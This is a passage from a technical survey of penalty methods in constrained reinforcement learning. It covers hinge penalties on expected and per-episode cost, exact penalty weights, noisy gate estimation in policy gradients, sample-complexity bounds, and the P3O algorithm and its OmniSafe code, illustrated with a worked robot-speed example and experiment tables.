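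The episode hinge lowers the score when costs are spread on both sides of the budget. When J_C is at least d,

E[ max(0, C − d) ] = (J_C − d) + E[ max(0, d − C) ]

so the additional penalty is β times the average amount of budget that episodes leave unused. The single coin leaves 2 units unused half the time, an average of 1, and its score is 2 lower. With a coin on only one crowded stretch, F is either 7 or 8, so no episode leaves any budget unused and the two hinges agree.

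A limit on the fraction of episodes over budget would not distinguish among these policies, because each exceeds the budget in exactly half of its episodes.

The policy that flips one coin at the start and the policy that flips a coin on each crowded stretch have the same occupancy measure, so no reward based only on the stretch and the speed distinguishes them. To express a hinge penalty on an episode's cost, the designer has to make the reward depend on the running cost too.

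### What the running cost leaves out

Adding the running cost to the state does not solve the problem when the limit is on expected cost. McMahan (2025) explains in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that expected cost depends on every branch an episode might have taken, while the running cost describes only the branch it took. If the robot has already driven seven stretches fast, whether an eighth would break the limit depends on what it would have done if an earlier coin had landed the other way.

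McMahan gives the agent a budget for its expected future cost. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The current cost plus the probability-weighted average of the assigned budgets must not exceed the agent's current budget. For example, if a fair coin flip in the environment determines which of two roads the agent takes, an agent with a budget of 7.5 can assign 5 to one road and 10 to the other. This is consistent with the result that no reward reproduces the hinge, because the agent's new actions commit it to budgets even for roads it does not end up taking. Checking these commitments also requires the transition probabilities, which an ordinary reward does not use.

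Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, who also constrain averages, add the multiplier to the state rather than the running cost. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) do track the running cost, but over one long run that never resets. Costs below the limit early in the run can therefore offset costs above it later.

Yu and colleagues charge each step the increase in a smoothed hinge, which is zero below the threshold, curves upward just above it and then rises in a straight line. The charges add up to a single penalty on the total violation at the end of the run. Because the hinge's slope is bounded, each step's reward is bounded too, which would not be true with an infinite penalty. They prove that over T steps, the lost reward and the total violation both grow at most roughly in proportion to √T, so their per-step averages shrink toward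 zero. Lost reward is measured against the best policy under a limit on long-run expected cost. A penalty on realized cost can therefore meet that kind of limit when a single run is long enough for chance variation to average out.

### Choosing between the penalties

When many drives share one supply of fuel, the designer should penalize expected cost. If each drive instead has its own seven units and can buy more at a price of 2 per unit, a hinge penalty on each episode with β = 2 equals the bill for the extra fuel. The price sets the weight, and the designer has no reason to make it large enough to prevent every excess.

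When fuel cannot be added during a drive, the limit has to hold in every episode. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery is empty, and Sootla and colleagues mention landing a plane. This stricter limit can reduce the reward. With a budget of 7.5, it lowers the robot's best reward from 17.5 to 17, because episodes with seven fast stretches can no longer offset episodes with eight.

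A limit on the probability of an accident is another kind of constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, with a suitable choice of cost, a limit on expected cost implies a limit on probability, but the two are not equivalent. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1. The expected cost is then at least the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step, so a limit on expected cost also limits that probability. But it may be far stricter than necessary. A policy that is unsafe for ten steps in 1% of episodes has an expected cost of 0.1, ten times the probability of an accident.

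### When the budget is zero

These distinctions disappear when costs are never negative and the budget is zero. Each hinge then applies to a number that is already at least zero and leaves it unchanged, so all three penalties equal β·J_C, which is also the per-step penalty with weight β. The constraints are equivalent too, because non-negative costs can average zero only if every step has zero cost with probability 1.

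The hinge is always active in this case, and the per-step penalty is itself exact. For the robot with d = 0, any weight above 3 makes driving slowly everywhere the only optimal policy.

If a finite problem has a zero-cost policy, some finite weight works. The weight has to exceed (J_R − R*)/J_C for every policy with positive cost, where R* is now the highest reward at zero cost. This ratio is bounded because the polytope of occupancy measures has finitely many corners, and no mixture of corners has a higher ratio than the best corner with positive cost.

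Limiting the cost C of every episode to d is equivalent to requiring that the excess, max(0, C − d), average zero, because the excess is never negative. In a finite problem, a finite penalty weight on the excess can therefore enforce the limit. For the robot with d = 7, any weight above 1 is enough. With d = 7.5, the eighth fast stretch adds 1 to the reward but only 0.5 to the excess, so the weight has to be above 2.

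An infinite problem may have policies with ever smaller costs whose gains in reward shrink more slowly. Suppose a robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, earns a reward of x and crashes with probability x². With a penalty of w per crash, it maximizes x − w·x², and for w ≥ ½ the best speed is 1/(2w). A larger penalty slows the robot down, but no finite penalty stops it, because the reward per unit of risk, 1/x, grows without limit as the speed approaches 0.

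### How large the penalty for failure must be

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions that rule this out for deterministic systems, where the current state and action determine the next state. The designer marks some states as failures. Some other states are doomed, meaning that the system has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failure. If every doomed state leads to failure within a fixed time T, then some finite penalty, and any larger one, makes every optimal policy both safe and as rewarding as safety allows.

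The bound on T is needed because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. Discounting with time constant τ multiplies a penalty that arrives after time T by e^(−T/τ), so the penalty has to be e^(T/τ) times larger to compensate. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf that can earn reward while falling off it. With their values and τ = 1, the required penalty is about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time and about 295 if it takes 5.

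Some common models of motion have no such bound. In a simple model of a walking robot, for example, there are states from which a fall is unavoidable but can take infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues consider this a flaw in the model near the boundary of safety, because real robots and people that can avoid a fall can also stop in about two steps.

The required penalty also depends on the task reward. In their satellite simulation, any positive penalty is sufficient if the satellite is rewarded only for being at rest at the target position. If it is rewarded for being near the target at any speed, the required penalty rises to 111, because the satellite can collect this reward in states from which it can no longer avoid failure.

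Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar condition that is easier to calculate. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every later step. They assume that any doomed state leads to an unsafe one within H steps. At worst, an agent that stays safe earns the lowest reward r_min forever. At best, an agent headed for failure earns the highest reward r_max for H steps and −C from then on. Safety is the better choice in every case if

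C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H is 10 and about 1.7 when H is 100. These values look small because the agent incurs the penalty C at every step after the failure.

The paper's appendix sketches an extension to random environments in which the designer accepts a failure probability up to p. Its penalty formula divides by qγᴴ − p, where q is the least probability that a doomed state leads to failure within H steps. The derivation requires this divisor to be positive, but the appendix also notes that q is at most p, which makes the divisor negative. The sketch therefore gives no valid penalty. Accepting some risk also amounts to setting a positive budget, for which a fixed penalty may not be exact.

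In experiments on four simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues recomputed C from the rewards observed so far and trained the agent partly on short predictions from a learned model. The agent matched or exceeded the rewards of several existing safe methods with a fraction of their violations. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent updates an estimate of the required penalty during training, instead of using a hand-picked value, and receives the current estimate as its reward in unsafe states.

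In theory, a penalty above the threshold can be arbitrarily large, but this applies to exact optimal policies. With a neural network, lowering the value of unsafe states can also change the values of safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety and the best safe reward in that case.

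## The policy gradient of the hinge needs an estimate of expected cost

No reward function reproduces the hinge on expected cost, but an agent can still learn to maximize the objective that contains it, H_β = J_R − β·max(0, J_C − d). Policy gradient methods need only the slope of the objective at the current policy. They change the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the objective, then measure the slope again. The slope of H_β combines the ordinary policy gradients of J_R and J_C with an on-off factor, the gate, which turns on the cost term when J_C exceeds d. The agent therefore needs an estimate of J_C to set the gate.

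### Estimating a gradient from episodes

Write ∇ for the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The policy gradient theorem states that

∇J_R = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (γᵗrₜ + γᵗ⁺¹rₜ₊₁ + …) ]

The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy and averages the expression in brackets, a method called REINFORCE. Actions that precede high rewards become more likely. The formula contains no derivative of the environment's dynamics, so the agent doesn't need a model of how its actions affect later states. Replacing r with c gives ∇J_C.

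For example, suppose the robot always drives the open stretches fast and drives each crowded stretch fast with probability p, its only parameter. Let K be the number of crowded stretches it drives fast in an episode. Over the episode, the ∇log π terms add up to (K − 5p)/(p(1 − p)), and the reward is 15 + K. The average of their product is the variance of K, 5p(1 − p), divided by p(1 − p). This equals 5, the slope of J_R = 15 + 5p. The calculation credits every action with the whole episode's reward. Rewards from before an action add noise but do not change the average.

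### The gate

By the chain rule,

∇H_β = ∇J_R − β · gate · ∇J_C

where the gate is the slope of the hinge, 1 if J_C exceeds d and 0 if J_C is below d. When J_C equals d, the hinge has a kink and no single slope, and any gate from 0 to 1 gives a valid generalized gradient. The product β·gate is the capped multiplier from the minimum form of H_β.

The robot's expected cost is J_C = 5 + 5p, so with d = 7 and β = 2 the gradient of its penalized objective with respect to p is 5 − 2·gate·5. This is +5 when p is below 0.4 and −5 when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.4 the expected cost equals d, and a gate of ½ makes the gradient zero. The product β·gate is then 1, which is the optimal multiplier λ*. Yang and colleagues use the same relation in their proof that solving the penalized problem solves the constrained one. Their multiplier for each constraint is β times its gate, divided by the number of constraints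 because they average the hinges.

Even with an exact gate, a fixed step size prevents the policy from settling. If each update changes p by 0.01 times the gradient, and p starts at 0.38, then p alternates between 0.38 and 0.43. The robot's expected cost alternates between 6.9 and 7.15, and the gate is 1 in half of the updates. The steps have to shrink for p to converge to 0.4.

### A reward that lasts for one update

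For one fixed policy, the gate is just a number. The gradient of H_β is then the same as the gradient of an ordinary expected sum of rewards, with the pseudo-reward

r − β · gate · c

A program that already estimates policy gradients can therefore handle the hinge with little change. Many such programs use actor-critic methods, which train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward and so reduce noise in the gradient. For the hinge, the agent can train one critic on reward and another on cost, then subtract β·gate times the predicted cost from the predicted reward. Neither critic has to be retrained from scratch when the gate changes.

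Milosevic and Scherf argue that this works for a wide class of algorithms. Common actor-critic methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), improve the policy in small steps and use only a local linear approximation of the objective, so it matters little whether the objective is linear overall, as long as it is differentiable. The hinge is differentiable everywhere except where expected cost equals the budget.

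They name Q-learning as the exception, since it looks for the best policy for a given reward instead of making a small improvement. For the robot, the pseudo-reward is r when the gate is 0 and r − 2c when it is 1. The best policies for these rewards have costs of 10 and 5, so fully solving either problem misses the budget of 7.

The agent also needs an estimate of its expected cost, J_C, to set the gate. A fast crowded stretch has a cost of 1 whether the robot's expected cost is 6 or 8, so no single step shows which pseudo-reward applies, and a single episode is only weak evidence. Episodes from earlier policies are also unreliable, because they reflect the expected cost of those policies. The agent therefore has to make a new estimate of J_C, or update its old one, each time the policy changes.

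### Training with a noisy gate

Suppose the robot runs some separate episodes before each update and sets the gate to 1 if their average cost exceeds 7, and to 0 otherwise. With β = 2, the average update is proportional to

5 − 10 · P(gate = 1)

If the robot runs only one such episode, the gate is 1 when K is at least 3. At the correct value, p = 0.4, this happens 32% of the time, so the average update is still positive and p keeps rising. The average update reaches zero at p = 0.5, where K is equally likely to be above or below 2.5. The expected cost there is 7.5, half a unit over budget.

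With ten episodes, the gate is much more accurate. At p = 0.5 it is wrong about 10% of the time, and p stops rising near 0.41, at an expected cost of 7.05. In both cases the updates balance when the gate averages 1/2, because β times that average equals λ* = 1. With an exact gate, the updates balance at the true optimum, but sampling noise shifts the balance to a different policy.

With the exact hinge, making β larger than necessary does not change the best policy. With a noisy gate, it makes the robot too cautious, because occasional false alarms have a large effect. With β = 20, the updates balance when the gate is 1 only 5% of the time. This happens at an expected cost of 5.95 if one episode sets the gate, about 6.5 if ten do, and about 6.8 if a hundred do. A designer who chooses a very large β to be safe therefore needs more episodes to estimate the gate.

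### The hinge of an expectation

In optimization theory, an objective like H_β is compositional because it applies one function, the hinge, to the expected value of another. Ordinary stochastic gradient methods rely on estimates that are right on average. A batch of episodes gives such an estimate of J_C, but applying the nonlinear hinge to that estimate introduces a bias. At p = 0.4, for example, the true hinge is zero, but the hinge computed from the average cost of ten episodes is about 0.14 on average, because batches above the budget contribute a positive amount and batches below it contribute zero.

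Yang and colleagues point out that estimating the constraint's value from a small batch at each step gives no convergence guarantee. For example, the robot with ten gate episodes settles at an expected cost of 7.05 however long it trains. Smaller steps don't help, because the error comes from the gate.

A larger batch reduces the error but is expensive. The alternative in their algorithm is to keep a running estimate u of how far the constraint function is above zero, which here means J_C − d, and to compute the gate from u. With one constraint, the update is

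u ← (1 − a) · (u + ĥ(new) − ĥ(old)) + a · ĥ(new)

Here a is a small weight, and ĥ(new) and ĥ(old) are estimates of J_C − d for the current and previous parameters, both computed from the same samples. Without the difference ĥ(new) − ĥ(old), this would be a plain moving average. With a = 0.1, a moving average of independent batches has 1/19 of the variance of a single batch, but it lags behind a changing policy. The difference term corrects the lag by adding the measured effect of the latest policy update to the old estimate.

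Yang and colleagues show that the error in u goes to zero if a shrinks and the policy's step size shrinks faster than √a. For a target accuracy ε, the number of steps in their bound grows as

β⁶ / ε⁶

so halving ε or doubling β multiplies the bound by 64. The batch size can stay constant. The result is an approximate KKT point, and the algorithm has to pick it at random from all the parameters it passed through. The parts of the guarantee that concern the constraint hold with probability close to 1. The sixth power of β is an upper bound and may be pessimistic, but it is another reason not to choose β much larger than λ*. For the squared hinge, whose weight has to grow as 1/ε, the same formula gives 1/ε¹², the figure that Yang and colleagues give for non-smooth problems.

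The guarantee assumes that the objective and constraint have bounded slopes and become convex when one adds a large enough quadratic term. It also requires the slope condition on violated constraints that the exactness result uses. Finally, when the parameters change, the mean squared change in the estimate ĥ from the same samples must be at most proportional to the square of the parameter change. This last assumption is awkward for reinforcement learning.

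This is natural when the samples are records in a fixed dataset, as in their experiments on fair classification and on learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy generates the samples. One could try to reuse the robot's random numbers, so that it drives fast through a crowded stretch whenever a number drawn between 0 and 1 is below p. If p changes by a small amount δ, the robot's speed on each crowded stretch switches with probability δ, and each switch changes the cost by one unit. The mean squared change is then about 5δ instead of a multiple of δ², so the assumption fails.

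Importance weights can fix this. The agent weights each episode from the current policy by its probability under the previous policy divided by its probability under the current one. These weights change smoothly with p if p stays away from 0 and 1. But each weight is a product of ratios, one per action, so it can become very large over a long episode. The fix is therefore easier for short tasks.

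### Smoothing the gate

An accurate estimate of J_C does not guarantee an accurate gate. If the true value is 6.99 and the estimate is 7.01, the estimate is off by 0.02 but the gate is completely wrong. Liu and Xu (2025), in *A SPIDER-Type Stochastic Subgradient Method for Expectation-Constrained Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*, deal with this by replacing the jump with a ramp:

gate = (J_C − d)/ν, cut off at 0 and 1

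The gate rises from 0 when J_C is at the budget to 1 when J_C exceeds it by ν, so a small error in J_C changes the gate by at most 1/ν times that error. The corresponding penalty is a hinge with a rounded corner.

The ramp slightly shifts the solution. When ∇J_R and ∇J_C balance, β·gate has to equal λ*, which happens at

J_C = d + ν·λ*/β

For the robot with β = 2 and ν = 0.2, this is 7.1. A smaller ν reduces the excess but makes the gate more sensitive to noise. Unlike the squared hinge, the smoothed hinge becomes an ordinary hinge once the violation exceeds ν, so β itself does not need to grow as the target accuracy improves.

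Liu and Xu also track the constraint's value, correcting the estimate at each step by differences and periodically refreshing it from a large batch. They need about 1/ε⁴ gradient estimates but 1/ε⁶ evaluations of the constraint. By this count, most of the sampling goes into estimating whether the constraint holds and by how much. If the constraint is an average over a fixed dataset of N records, the number of evaluations falls to about √N/ε⁴, but an agent that generates new episodes still needs 1/ε⁶.

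Liu and Xu criticize the slope condition of Yang and colleagues as much more restrictive when the constraints are not smooth, because it rules out any point over the limit where the combined slope of the violated constraints is close to zero. Their own condition roughly requires that a strictly feasible point is available. Yang and colleagues reply that their method works directly with the hinge and can sample a few constraints at a time, while Liu and Xu's has to update the estimates for all constraints at every step. Sampling constraints gives no advantage when there is only one budget.

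In *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine a smoothed hinge with the same kind of running estimate that Yang and colleagues use. They also average the gradient estimates over time, a standard technique in training neural networks called momentum. When the smoothing width is proportional to ε, the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε multiplies it by 32 instead of 64. For smooth constraints, their simpler algorithm needs one update per step and allows the adaptive step sizes common in deep learning, but it has the same sample requirement.

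### Gradients of functions of the occupancy measure

The pseudo-reward for the hinge is an instance of a general rule. In terms of the occupancy measure q, the objective is

F(q) = Σₛ,ₐ q(s, a)·r(s, a) − β·max(0, Σₛ,ₐ q(s, a)·c(s, a) − d)

The derivative of the penalized objective with respect to q(s, a) is r(s, a) − β·gate·c(s, a), the same pseudo-reward as before. For any differentiable function of q, the policy gradient is the ordinary one with the function's derivative in place of the reward. For instance, if the objective is the entropy of q, the pseudo-reward is −log q(s, a) − 1, which is highest for the pairs the agent visits least.

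Lin and colleagues build an algorithm on this rule for concave functions. In each round, it estimates how the environment responds to actions, then the occupancy measure of the current policy and the resulting pseudo-reward. It evaluates the policy optimistically, adding a bonus where data are scarce, and updates the policy once. These local steps lead to a global guarantee because a concave function never rises above its linear approximation, so the pseudo-reward at the current policy gives an upper bound on how much better the best policy can be.

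One version collects a new batch of episodes each round and needs about 1/ε⁴ episodes in total. The other collects one episode per round and keeps the old ones. It uses the stored episodes to estimate the transition probabilities, then calculates which states the current policy would visit. Simply averaging over the stored episodes would not work, because they come from earlier policies. The second version needs about 1/ε² episodes in total, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. Both guarantees apply to a mixture of the policies from all rounds.

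The guarantees do not cover the hinge on J_C because Lin and colleagues assume that the objective is a sum of separate functions, one for each step of the episode, and that each derivative depends on one or a limited number of entries of the occupancy measure. The hinge's gate depends on the visits to all costly pairs at all steps. They also assume that the derivative changes smoothly, while the gate jumps. The hinge is easier than their problems in one respect, because the agent needs only a single number, J_C, to compute its pseudo-reward, whereas for entropy it must estimate a separate frequency for every state and action.

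*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated gradient steps for each new objective. The method first trains a family of randomized policies on recorded data, then searches the family for the highest-scoring one. This search compares scores directly, so it would not need a gate for the hinge. It would still need an estimate of J_C for every candidate policy, because the score depends on it.

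### Using one batch for everything

The robot example uses separate episodes to set the gate and to estimate the gradients. An agent could save data by using the same episodes for both, but doing this with a single episode changes the objective. The cost part of the update becomes the episode's cost C times its ∇log π terms if C exceeds the budget of 7, and zero otherwise. On average, this is the gradient of an expected cost that counts only the episodes over budget, which is the harsh penalty that Jiang and colleagues tested. With β = 2, the robot settles at an expected cost of about 5.6.

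If the robot uses C − 7 in place of C, it settles at about 6.9 instead. In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting a constant from the cost doesn't change the average update, because the ∇log π terms average to zero. But here the gate keeps only episodes with C > 7, and over those episodes the terms don't average to zero. The average update with C − 7 is the gradient of the hinge on each episode's cost, E[max(0, C − 7)].

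With a larger batch, each episode has less influence on the gate and the problem fades. The average of a product differs from the product of the averages by the covariance, which is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a gate between 0 and 1 is at most ½, and that of a gradient estimate from B episodes is σ/√B, where σ is the standard deviation for one episode. Reusing the batch therefore changes the average update by at most

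β·σ / (2√B)

The agent therefore needs J_C as a separate quantity, but not necessarily separate data. It can estimate J_C from the batch it already has, from a running estimate, or from a cost critic's predictions at the starting states. Each choice leaves some error in the gate, and with the critic, that error depends on how accurate the critic is.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, by Florian Wolf, Ilvas Fatkhullin and Niao He, works out the single-batch approach in detail for a related problem. The agent has no external reward and tries to visit states and actions as evenly as possible, which means maximizing the entropy of its occupancy measure. A constraint limits its expected cost or how far it departs from an example policy. The main method uses the squared hinge, so the gate becomes twice the current violation. Each round of the algorithm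 has five steps:

1. Run B episodes with the current policy.
2. Estimate the occupancy measure by counting visits in the batch, with later visits discounted.
3. Compute the pseudo-rewards for entropy and for the squared hinge from this estimate.
4. Use these pseudo-rewards to estimate the policy gradient from the same B episodes.
5. Change the parameters by a small step, keeping them within a fixed range.

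For a cost constraint, the penalty's pseudo-reward depends on the average cost of the batch, which the estimated occupancy measure already contains. The paper describes the method as needing no separate estimate of the constraint's value, which is true of the sampling, since the method needs no extra episodes.

Wolf and colleagues prove that the bias of the gradient estimate has two parts. The first comes from cutting off an endless task after H steps and shrinks roughly as γᴴ. The second comes from estimating the pseudo-reward and is at most proportional to 1/√B. This second part would be zero if the pseudo-reward were computed from the true occupancy measure. The estimated measure is off by about 1/√B, and the pseudo-reward is off by a similar amount because the squared hinge has no jump in its slope. The proof does not assume the two uses of the batch are independent.

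When the expected cost is well above the budget, the bias from reuse falls faster than this bound. The estimated violation and the estimated cost gradient are both averages over the same B episodes, so their covariance is 1/B times the covariance for a single episode. Using two independent batches would remove this bias but require twice as many episodes.

### How many episodes the guarantee requires

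With a fixed penalty weight β, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best penalized score grows as β/ε, and the batch size as β²/ε². But with the squared hinge, meeting the constraint to within ε requires β to grow as 1/ε. The paper then aims for a penalized score within about ε of the optimum, which gives

- about 1/ε² rounds,
- about 1/ε⁴ episodes in each round, and
- about 1/ε⁶ episodes in total.

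Logarithmic factors come on top, and the length of each episode grows only with log(1/ε).

The bound of Yang and colleagues also has the exponent 6, but it only guarantees an approximate KKT point. Wolf and colleagues guarantee that the final policy is within ε of the best one, in expectation, and exceeds the constraint by at most ε on average. Many earlier guarantees apply only to averages over all rounds, where slack in some rounds can cancel violations in others.

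This stronger result requires nearby occupancy measures to come from nearby parameters, so that the parameters can follow a straight path toward the optimal measure. The paper verifies this for finite problems with a separate parameter for nearly every state-action pair, if every state has some chance of being the starting state. For a typical neural network, it remains an assumption. The paper also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists, and it smooths the entropy slightly because the entropy's slope is otherwise infinite for state-action pairs that the agent never visits.

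The appendix compares the squared and plain hinges when gradients are exact. If the objective and constraint are smooth, the squared hinge needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations. If they are not, it needs about 1/ε⁶, while the plain hinge needs about 1/ε³ and works with a constant weight of at least 2λ* + 2. These results exclude sampling noise, so they do not establish how many episodes the plain hinge would need with the single-batch method. The proof of the 1/√B bound does not carry over directly, because the plain hinge's pseudo-reward jumps at the budget.

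### Experiments with the single-batch method

Wolf and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with four holes in the middle. A hole has a cost of 50, every other square has a cost of −0.001, and the expected cost must not exceed zero. They compared it with a primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier alongside the policy, after trying seven values for each of that method's three main settings. They repeated the comparison on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole while staying within a limited range. The table gives the share of saved policies from late in training that were no more than 0.1 or 0.01 over the limit:

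| Task | Method | At most 0.1 over | At most 0.01 over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Squared hinge | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Grid | Primal-dual | 65.3% | 51.0% |
| Cart and pole | Squared hinge | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| Cart and pole | Primal-dual | 70.0% | 53.3% |

The primal-dual policies oscillated around the limit. On the cart, the squared-hinge policies were also better at the task, with 86% of the saved policies keeping the pole up for more than 60 steps, compared with 42% of the primal-dual ones. The grid results cover ten training runs and the cart results five. Because the saved policies within a run resemble one another, the thousands of policies behind each percentage are weaker evidence than the same number of independent policies would be.

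The batches were far smaller than the theory requires. On the grid, the researchers tried 8, 24 and 72 episodes per round and found no sign that they needed batches close to 1/ε⁴. Larger batches helped mainly when the researchers also increased the step size.

The method also worked across a wide range of penalty weights. On the grid, once β was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further slowed training but barely changed the final entropy. Raising β from 0.005 to 100 increased the time to convergence from about 2,200 rounds to about 10,000. On the cart, entropy showed no clear trend for weights from 10 to 200, but it varied so much between runs that a moderate effect would be hard to see.

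How large β must be depends on the units of cost. When the cost of a hole was lowered from 50 to 2, similar results required a larger β. If holes were the only source of cost, the squared penalty would shrink by a factor of 25², or 625, and β would have to grow by the same factor to restore it. With a plain hinge, the factor would be 25.

These experiments show that one modest batch per round can be enough to estimate both the violation and the gradients, but they are easier than the robot's problem in two ways. Entropy is curved, so the best occupancy measure is unique, whereas many of the robot's policies tie at the optimal multiplier. The squared hinge's effective multiplier also changes in proportion to the violation, while the plain hinge's multiplier jumps between 0 and β whenever the estimate of J_C crosses the budget. At the constrained optimum, that estimate falls on the wrong side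 of the budget about half of the time, even with a very large batch.

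## Hinge penalties in safe reinforcement learning algorithms

Practical algorithms have to train neural networks, reuse each batch of episodes for many small updates, and handle a noisy estimate of J_C. Zhang and colleagues added the plain hinge penalty to PPO to get Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, or P3O. Later papers use P3O as a baseline and modify its penalty.

### P3O's loss, term by term

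P3O collects a batch of episodes with the current policy π_k, then takes several gradient steps on that batch before collecting another. It minimizes

L = L_R + κ·max(0, L_C)

L_R = −E[ min( ρ·A_R, clip(ρ)·A_R ) ]

L_C = E[ max( ρ·A_C, clip(ρ)·A_C ) ] + (1 − γ)·(J_C(π_k) − d)

where κ is the hinge weight (β elsewhere), E averages over the states and actions in the batch, and ρ is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the current policy's. The reward advantage A_R is how much more future reward the agent expects after this action than after its usual behavior in the same state. The cost advantage A_C is the same for cost.

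L_R is the standard PPO loss. It makes actions with a positive reward advantage more likely, but clip(ρ) keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so the loss stops improving once an action's probability has changed by 20% in the favorable direction.

The first part of L_C predicts how the new policy will change the expected cost. The change in J_C from the current policy to the new one exactly equals the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by 1 − γ. The average of ρ·A_C over the batch approximates that average advantage. The second part is the measured excess over the budget, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on the same scale. Apart from the clipping, L_C is therefore a prediction of (1 − γ)·(J_C − d) for the new policy, and the hinge is applied to that prediction.

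### What the measured cost contributes

Suppose the robot drives the open stretches fast and each crowded stretch fast with probability 0.6, so its expected cost is 8 and the budget is 7. On a crowded stretch, driving fast has a cost advantage of 0.4 and driving slowly has one of −0.6. There is no discounting, so the advantages can be summed over the ten stretches without the factor 1 − γ. For a new probability p, the unclipped quantity inside the hinge is

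5·(p − 0.6) + (8 − 7)

The penalty reaches zero at p = 0.4, where the expected cost is 7. Without the measured excess of 1, it would reach zero at p = 0.6, the current policy. With κ = 2, raising p would then add less reward than penalty, and lowering p would lose reward without reducing the penalty, so the robot would stay at a cost of 8. It would also stay at a cost of 6 if it started there, because the loss would no longer contain d.

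Clipping slows the correction. The maximum in L_C makes the estimate of the new cost pessimistic by limiting how far it can fall when costly actions become less likely. With κ = 2, exact estimates and each update solved completely, the robot's expected cost falls from 8 to 7.6, then to 7.12, then to 7. Each update requires a new measurement of J_C to determine how much excess cost remains.

### The code in OmniSafe

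OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a version of P3O. Its cost loss is

κ·max(0, mean(ρ·A_C) + J_C − d)

The code takes J_C from a logged statistic called EpCost and subtracts the configured cost limit. Unlike the paper, it does not clip ρ in this term or multiply the excess by 1 − γ.

The missing factor changes when the hinge switches off during an update. With γ = 0.99 and an excess of 1, the paper's hinge switches off once the average of ρ·A_C has fallen by 0.01. In the code, this average has to fall by 1, which is unlikely in one small policy update if the advantages are in the units of cost. The code's hinge will therefore usually stay on or off for the whole update, except when J_C is very close to the limit. While it is on, the size of J_C − d does not affect the gradient. The code thus behaves much like the simple gate, which depends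 on the measured cost and stays fixed until the next batch.

The paper defines J_C as a discounted sum, but the name EpCost suggests an undiscounted total for the episode. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps is only about 2.5 when discounted at 0.99. Benchmarks usually state their limits for whole episodes, so it makes sense to compare the undiscounted total with the limit. But the cost advantages then predict changes in a different quantity from the one the code measures.

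The comment above the code gives a formula with only ρ·A_C. A programmer who implemented that formula instead of the code would leave out the budget, as in the robot example.

### What the exactness theorem covers

The exactness theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers an update problem in which the average is over the states that the new policy would visit. By the exact identity for expected reward and cost, the problem for a single update is therefore equivalent to the whole constrained problem, so solving it once would be enough.

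P3O can't do this, because it has no episodes from the new policy yet. It uses states from the current policy instead. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error by a multiple of

κ·m·√δ

where m is the number of constraints and δ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the current ones. The bound gets worse as κ grows. P3O keeps δ small by clipping and by ending an update early when the policy has moved too far.

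Most of their experiments' robustness to κ probably comes from another change, which is to normalize the advantages. The algorithm rescales the estimated reward and cost advantages so that each has a standard deviation of about 1. If the original standard deviations are σ_R and σ_C, the gradient with the hinge on is proportional to

∇J_R − κ·(σ_R/σ_C)·∇J_C

So κ·σ_R/σ_C, the penalty weight in the original units, has to exceed λ*. The experiments use κ = 20, which gives a weight of 2 if cost advantages vary ten times as much as reward advantages, and 200 if they vary a tenth as much. This scaling makes one value of κ usable on tasks with very different units, but it also means that the penalty weight changes during training even when κ is constant, because σ_R and σ_C change.

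Normalization also changes where the hinge switches off within an update, because it puts the predicted change in standard deviations but leaves the measured excess in its original units. It does not affect whether the hinge is active at the start of an update, because ρ is then 1 and the advantages average zero, so the hinge depends only on the measured excess.

Besides the version with a fixed weight κ, the paper gives one that multiplies κ by a constant factor after each gradient step, up to a maximum. Zhang and colleagues report that both versions work.

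### The 2022 experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with three other methods on two single-constraint tasks. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow safe region. In PointGather, a simulated point robot collects apples and should avoid bombs. The researchers trained each method in five runs of 10 million steps, with about 30 episodes per update.

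| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |

PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with an adaptive multiplier. FOCOPS also uses a multiplier for the cost, but it first finds an improved policy without regard to the network and then fits the network to that policy.

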